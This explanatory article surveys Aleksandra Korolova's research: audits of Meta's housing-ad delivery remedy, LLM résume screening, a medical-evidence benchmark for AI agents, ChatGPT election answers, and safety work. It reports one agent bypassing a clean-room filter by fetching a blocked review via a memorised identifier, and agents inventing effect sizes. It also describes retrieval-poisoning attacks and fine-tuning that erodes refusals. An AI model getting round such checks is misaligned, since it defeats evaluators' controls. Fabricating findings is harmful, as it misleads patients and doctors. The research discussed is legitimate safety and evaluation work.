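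VRS compares each group's share of an ad's impressions (the times it appears on a screen) with the group's eligible share, which is its share of all ad impressions the targeted audience received over the previous 30 days. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but 40% of the ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½(10 + 10) = 10%. VRS then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to reduce the variance. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10% for sex in 91.7% of ads and for estimated race in 81%.

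Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, found serious gaps in the settlement's terms. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman has equal impressions by gender, and would pass if men and women made up equal shares of the eligible audience. They recommended counting people reached instead of impressions. The targets also give small and large campaigns equal weight. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% received 78.9% of the impressions, so a platform could leave most impressions uncorrected and still meet the 81% target. Imana and colleagues had no evidence that Meta was doing this.

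### Testing Meta's remedy

Korolova, Imana, Heidemann and Zeyu Shen then tested VRS by running the same ad with and without the housing label, which switches VRS on. They used ads for other things, such as golf and a hair product, because leaving the label off a real housing ad would have broken Meta's rules. Six ads, two characteristics (race and gender) and three audiences gave 36 pairs.

VRS reduced variance as the settlement required. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without VRS, and VRS brought it below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by gender was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases without VRS, so there was less to reduce. The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for each group's share of the eligible audience, so they estimated the shares from the average results of the ads that ran with VRS. This makes the test somewhat circular, but the sizes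 of the matched audiences gave almost identical shares, so the finding probably holds.

On average, ads with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. For the hair-product ad, both groups lost viewers in four of six comparisons, so the result became more equal partly because fewer people saw the ad. The two versions ran on separate audiences to avoid bidding against each other, so they may have faced slightly different competition.

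Meta's voluntary extension of VRS to job and credit ads looked much weaker. Black users made up 60–65% of the people shown the hair-product ad without VRS, 43–44% when it was labelled as a housing ad, and 55–60% when it was labelled as a job or credit ad. This was only one ad with three audiences, but it is a good reason not to assume that job seekers get the same protection as people looking for housing.

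As an alternative, the researchers split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost per person. They did not offer it as a finished solution, since equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences. The settlement also stops Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting options based on race or sex, so Meta would have to split the budget itself, using the estimates of race it already uses for VRS. The experiment does show that fairer delivery need not cost as much as it does under VRS.

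Splitting a budget also requires knowing which group each person belongs to. Google labels some users male or female and others "unknown", and a campaign aimed only at the labelled groups leaves out the rest, who may be more likely to be poor or non-binary. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026), who did not work on the 2025 study, built on its method to design a split that includes the unknown users. They ran it in January and February 2025 with a state agency that was using Google ads to promote help for small businesses. It produced less skew than a campaign that ignored gender and cost less than one that targeted only the labelled groups.

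Court oversight of Meta was due to last until 27 June 2026. The Justice Department last updated its summary of the case in January 2025, and it remains unclear whether the oversight was extended or whether Meta has changed VRS since June 2026.

### Letting auditors in

The settlement provided for an outside reviewer. Meta proposed Guidehouse, a consultancy, and the Justice Department accepted it. Meta pays for the reviews. Guidehouse checks the calculations on totals that Meta supplies, but it has no access to Meta's internal data and doesn't run test ads. Independent researchers can run ads, but they have to infer what the platform did from who saw the ads, which is expensive. The 2021 job audit cost nearly $5,000, and an earlier audit of political ads by Korolova and members of the 2019 team cost up to $13,000.

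Korolova, Imana and Heidemann want platforms to support outside audits by providing the limited access to relevance scores proposed in the CAREER project, so that auditors would not have to rely on inferences from an ad's audience. In their 2021 paper, they had already recommended replacing cruder privacy protections, such as LinkedIn's practice of hiding small counts, with differential privacy. Hiding small counts can distort an auditor's statistics by an unknown amount. Differential privacy also distorts them, but an auditor who knows how much noise the platform adds can allow for it.

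They also recognised some of the risks, such as an advertiser posing as an auditor to study its competitors, or an auditor losing independence by depending on a platform's cooperation. Relevance scores also do not fully explain who sees an ad. In the 2019 study, changing the budget alone changed who saw an ad, and an auditor who looked only at the scores would miss that.

Meta uses differential privacy, adding noise to the figures that VRS works from and to those it sends Guidehouse. It discloses neither ε, which sets the strength of the privacy guarantee, nor how often it adds noise within VRS. If an outside test disagreed with Meta's figures, Meta could blame the noise. It is also unclear what the noise protects, since Meta estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes with a public method that anyone with those details could use. Imana and colleagues recommended that future settlements require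 certification that a platform has applied differential privacy properly. They also argued that test ads would strengthen official reviews by giving the reviewer some evidence that didn't come from the platform.

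## Evaluating AI systems and advising governments

Korolova described four connected lines of research on her home page in late 2026: auditing algorithms, measuring interventions that companies have deployed, building systems that preserve privacy, and evaluating and safeguarding generative AI. The first three continue her work on advertising and differential privacy. The fourth is newer, and she does much of it with a group at Princeton that includes Jane Castleman, Zeyu Shen, Blossom Metevier, Max Springer and Hayoung Jung.

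### Validity in hiring tools

Korolova's advertising audits dealt with fairness, meaning whether a system treats demographic groups differently. Hiring tools also raise the question of validity, meaning whether the tool prefers the better-qualified candidate. A tool that flipped a coin would choose men and women equally often but be useless. Even if a tool always picked the better candidate when there was one, it would still discriminate if it chose the man whenever two candidates were equal.

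Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested nine general-purpose language models on both counts. Past hiring decisions make a poor answer key, because the people who made them may have been wrong or biased. The researchers instead built pairs of résumés for which they knew the right answer, starting from 186 real job descriptions:

1. List the qualifications that the job requires and those that the employer would merely prefer.
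2. Have a language model write a résumé with exactly the required ones.
3. Make a weaker version by removing one, two or three required qualifications, or a stronger one by adding preferred ones.
4. Ask the model under test to pick the better candidate or decline to choose.

They also made pairs of equally qualified candidates by rewording a résumé and adding different signals of race and gender. For these pairs, the right answer is to decline to choose between the candidates.

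| Model | Picked the better candidate, one qualification apart | Picked the better candidate, three apart | Declined to choose between equals (software engineering) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

The ranges cover two sets of résumés, one written by Claude and one by Gemini. The one-qualification column probably matters most, because a popular job attracts many applicants who are nearly alike.

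Llama 3.3 70B did no better than chance on the closest pairs, but in 94% of its errors overall, it chose neither candidate. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, picked the weaker candidate in 65% of its errors. Castleman and colleagues prefer errors in which the model chooses neither candidate, because a person can still review the pair. But a screener that often makes no choice saves the employer little work.

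Race and gender made little difference to the errors when one candidate was clearly better, but mattered more when the candidates were equally qualified. When the résumés included awards that named a demographic group, the models wrongly chose white men over an equally qualified candidate 14% of the time, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups. The researchers suggest that developers may have overcorrected for earlier bias against women and Black candidates. The test may also explain part of the gap, because an award from an association of white professionals would look odd on a real résumé. GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups when it had to choose.

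These scores probably overstate how well the models judge candidates. In each unequal pair, the better candidate has all of the other's qualifications and more, so the model never has to weigh a degree against years of experience. When the researchers started from real résumés posted on Reddit, the models picked the better candidate 9 percentage points less often on average. However, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger, newer ones generally did better.

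Korolova also worked with Tina Behzad, Siddartha Devic, Vatsal Sharan and David Kempe on an outside fairness evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search, a tool recruiters use to find candidates. They presented it at AAAI, a leading AI conference, in 2026. Her earlier audit of job ads on LinkedIn does not show whether this tool is fair, because the tool ranks people instead of delivering ads.

### Testing AI on medical evidence

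*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can find the studies on a medical question, weigh them and write a sound conclusion. Korolova and Manoel Horta Ribeiro jointly advised the work. The questions and reference answers in the team's benchmark, SciConBench, come from Cochrane reviews, widely regarded as the gold standard for summarising medical evidence. The benchmark had 9,214 questions by October 2026 and grows every month.

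An agent with a web browser can look up the Cochrane review. To prevent this, the researchers put a filter, which they call a clean room, between the agent and the web. It removes the review, pages that mention Cochrane, and search results newer than the review. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, bypassed the filter by using a review identifier memorized in training to fetch the article from another database. The researchers then blocked this method.

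To score an answer, a program splits it into single facts, and an AI judge compares them with the review:

- **Precision** is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that it contradicts.
- **Recall** is the share of the facts in the review's conclusions that the agent's answer covers.
- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

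Suppose an agent states 30 facts, of which the review supports 15 and contradicts 3. Its precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If it also covers 4 of the review's 10 facts, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is about 0.42.

The main test used eight systems and 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended. OpenAI's o3-deep-research did best, with an average F1 of 0.508 on the open web and 0.337 in the clean room. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.291 from memory, 0.382 with web access and 0.297 in the clean room, so nearly all its gain from the web disappeared when it couldn't look up the answer. In 18 of the 20 agent logs the researchers read, the agent made mistakes when drawing conclusions from what it had found, such as inventing the size of a treatment's effect.

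The answers were somewhat better than the low scores suggest. GPT-5.1 stated about 53 facts per answer in the clean room, while the reference conclusions contain about 10 or 11. A true fact still lowers precision if the review's text doesn't support it. Support is also hard to judge. Two doctors agreed on only 69% of the support labels, and the AI judge matched their labels about as often. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95, but that is close to grading the answer key against itself, and a second team of experts might score much lower.

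Depending on the system, 45% to 84% of answers included at least one fact that the review contradicted, although the doctors' guidelines counted overstatement as contradiction. Jung and colleagues found the same problem in products that patients and doctors already use. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, scored 0.522, and about 51% of its answers contradicted the review. Google's AI Overview scored 0.384, with contradictions in 56% of answers. Both products could have found the review online, since this test had no clean room.

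Newer models perform better. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 in the clean room, though no model tested there exceeded 0.49 on precision, recall or F1. SciConBench's live dashboard shows monthly results for the latest model from each of seven leading labs, alongside three fixed models for comparison.

Korolova also co-wrote LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, with many others. Google cited the test in its evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, according to Korolova.

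### ChatGPT and the 2026 midterm elections

ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations, so two people may get different answers to the same question about an election. Researchers can't detect this with a new test account, so a team at CITP recruited 160 American users and had them ask questions from their own accounts in the last days before the November 2026 midterms. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project, presents the first results. Korolova announced the results on her home page but didn't describe her part in the project.

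Each participant asked the same questions twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. The two answers without memory showed how much the wording varies by chance. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without information about whether memory was on.

ChatGPT's answers with and without memory differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

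The effect is small, and the Algorithms+Elections Project describes the analysis as preliminary. The evidence that memory changes the slant (p < 0.001) is stronger than the evidence that it favours the user's side (p < 0.05). The ratings don't measure whether the answers changed anyone's vote.

### Safeguarding AI models

AI systems that search the web can repeat whatever they find there, so someone can plant a false page to change the answer. Fetching documents for a model to use in its answer is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. With Shen, Basileal Imana and three others, Korolova developed a defence called ReliabilityRAG, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. They describe it as provably robust, meaning that its protection comes with a mathematical guarantee, though any such guarantee depends on its assumptions about the attacker. Her group has also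 studied adversarial attacks, in which someone designs an input to make a model misbehave.

A language model's safety training can also fail without an attacker. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and other companies then fine-tune them, or train them further for a particular job. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning can make models less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new data are harmless, such as maths problems. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposed an explanation.

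A model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training moves the model through a space with one dimension for each parameter, and safety seems to depend on only a few directions in that space. If 100 directions out of a billion matter, on average only one ten-millionth of a random step's squared length lies along them. Training a model on maths should therefore barely change its refusals.

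Springer, Korolova and their co-authors argue that this reasoning fails because training doesn't move in a straight line. A car may start out parallel to a cliff edge, but if its wheels are turned slightly towards the edge, it will drift closer and closer. Their theory has three conditions:

1. Safety depends on a few directions, and even small moves along them do a lot of damage.
2. Fine-tuning starts out almost at right angles to those directions.
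3. The curvature of the new task's loss, which measures the model's errors on that task, bends the path towards them.

If all three hold, the drift in the sensitive directions grows at least with the square of training time *t*, and the damage grows with the square of the drift. Leaving out smaller terms, and weighting the drift by how sensitive each direction is:

drift ≥ ½γ*t*²

damage ≥ ½(½γ*t*²)² = γ²*t*⁴/8

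Here γ (gamma) measures how strongly the path bends. Doubling the training time multiplies this minimum damage by 16. That could explain why a model seems safe for a while and then fails quickly, and why a defence that blocks the sensitive directions only at the start may not last. The formula applies only to the early part of training.

The researchers then fine-tuned two small models and gave them 520 harmful requests. An AI judge scored the responses from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). These are the results when fine-tuning could change all the parameters:

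| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning on a hundred maths problems increased Qwen's harmfulness almost as much as fine-tuning on openly harmful examples, but had little effect on Llama. Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but their figures don't quite support this. When they used LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters, Llama's harmfulness score was 1.10 after training on either maths problems or dialogue summaries, compared with 1.11 before.

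The experiments also did not test the central part of the theory. The researchers confirmed that the models have a few especially sensitive directions, but measuring the bend in the path would have taken too much computing power, so they measured how far fine-tuning had moved the parameters in those directions. This mostly separated the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones with full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA. Developers can also calculate the score only after fine-tuning the model, so they could use it as a warning before safety tests but not before training.

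*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model's internal representation of safety in place but disrupts the later layers that turn it into a refusal. If so, a defence could concentrate on those layers.

### The UN panel and IASEAI

Korolova is one of 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 applicants. The General Assembly had created the panel by consensus in August 2025, but the United States objected when the Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026. Their three-year term runs to February 2029.

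The panel assesses research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. It cannot make or enforce rules, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and its findings don't need UN approval. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Korolova under Latvia. She serves alongside researchers from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, whose advertising system she has spent years auditing.

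The panel's first annual report was due at a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Korolova mentions her service on her home page but doesn't say which parts of the panel's work she contributed to. The report's conclusions are collective and are not evidence of her personal views.

In July 2026, Korolova was also elected to the council of the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence (IASEAI), whose conference had accepted the résumé study. She has a two-year term on the council's research committee. She had already served on the interim council before the association held elections, according to *SPIAccolades* (2026), a notice from Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs.

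### Her public position on AI

In public, Korolova mainly argues that outsiders need to be able to examine AI. On her home page, she writes that the most consequential algorithms and AI systems are also "the least inspectable". She says her work aims to give policymakers independent evidence and a wider choice of solutions, and that her group's audits have shaped litigation, regulation and platforms' practices. As the Meta case showed, the public record supports her claim about platforms more clearly than her claim about litigation.

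Her more specific recommendations appear in co-authored papers. In the résumé study, she and her colleagues call for validity audits of any commercial hiring tool built on a language model. They also argue that models making high-stakes decisions should decline to choose when in doubt. In the paper on fine-tuning, she and her co-authors ask whether current ways of releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are compatible with safety. She and Castleman also write a blog, *Eclectic Notes on AI*.
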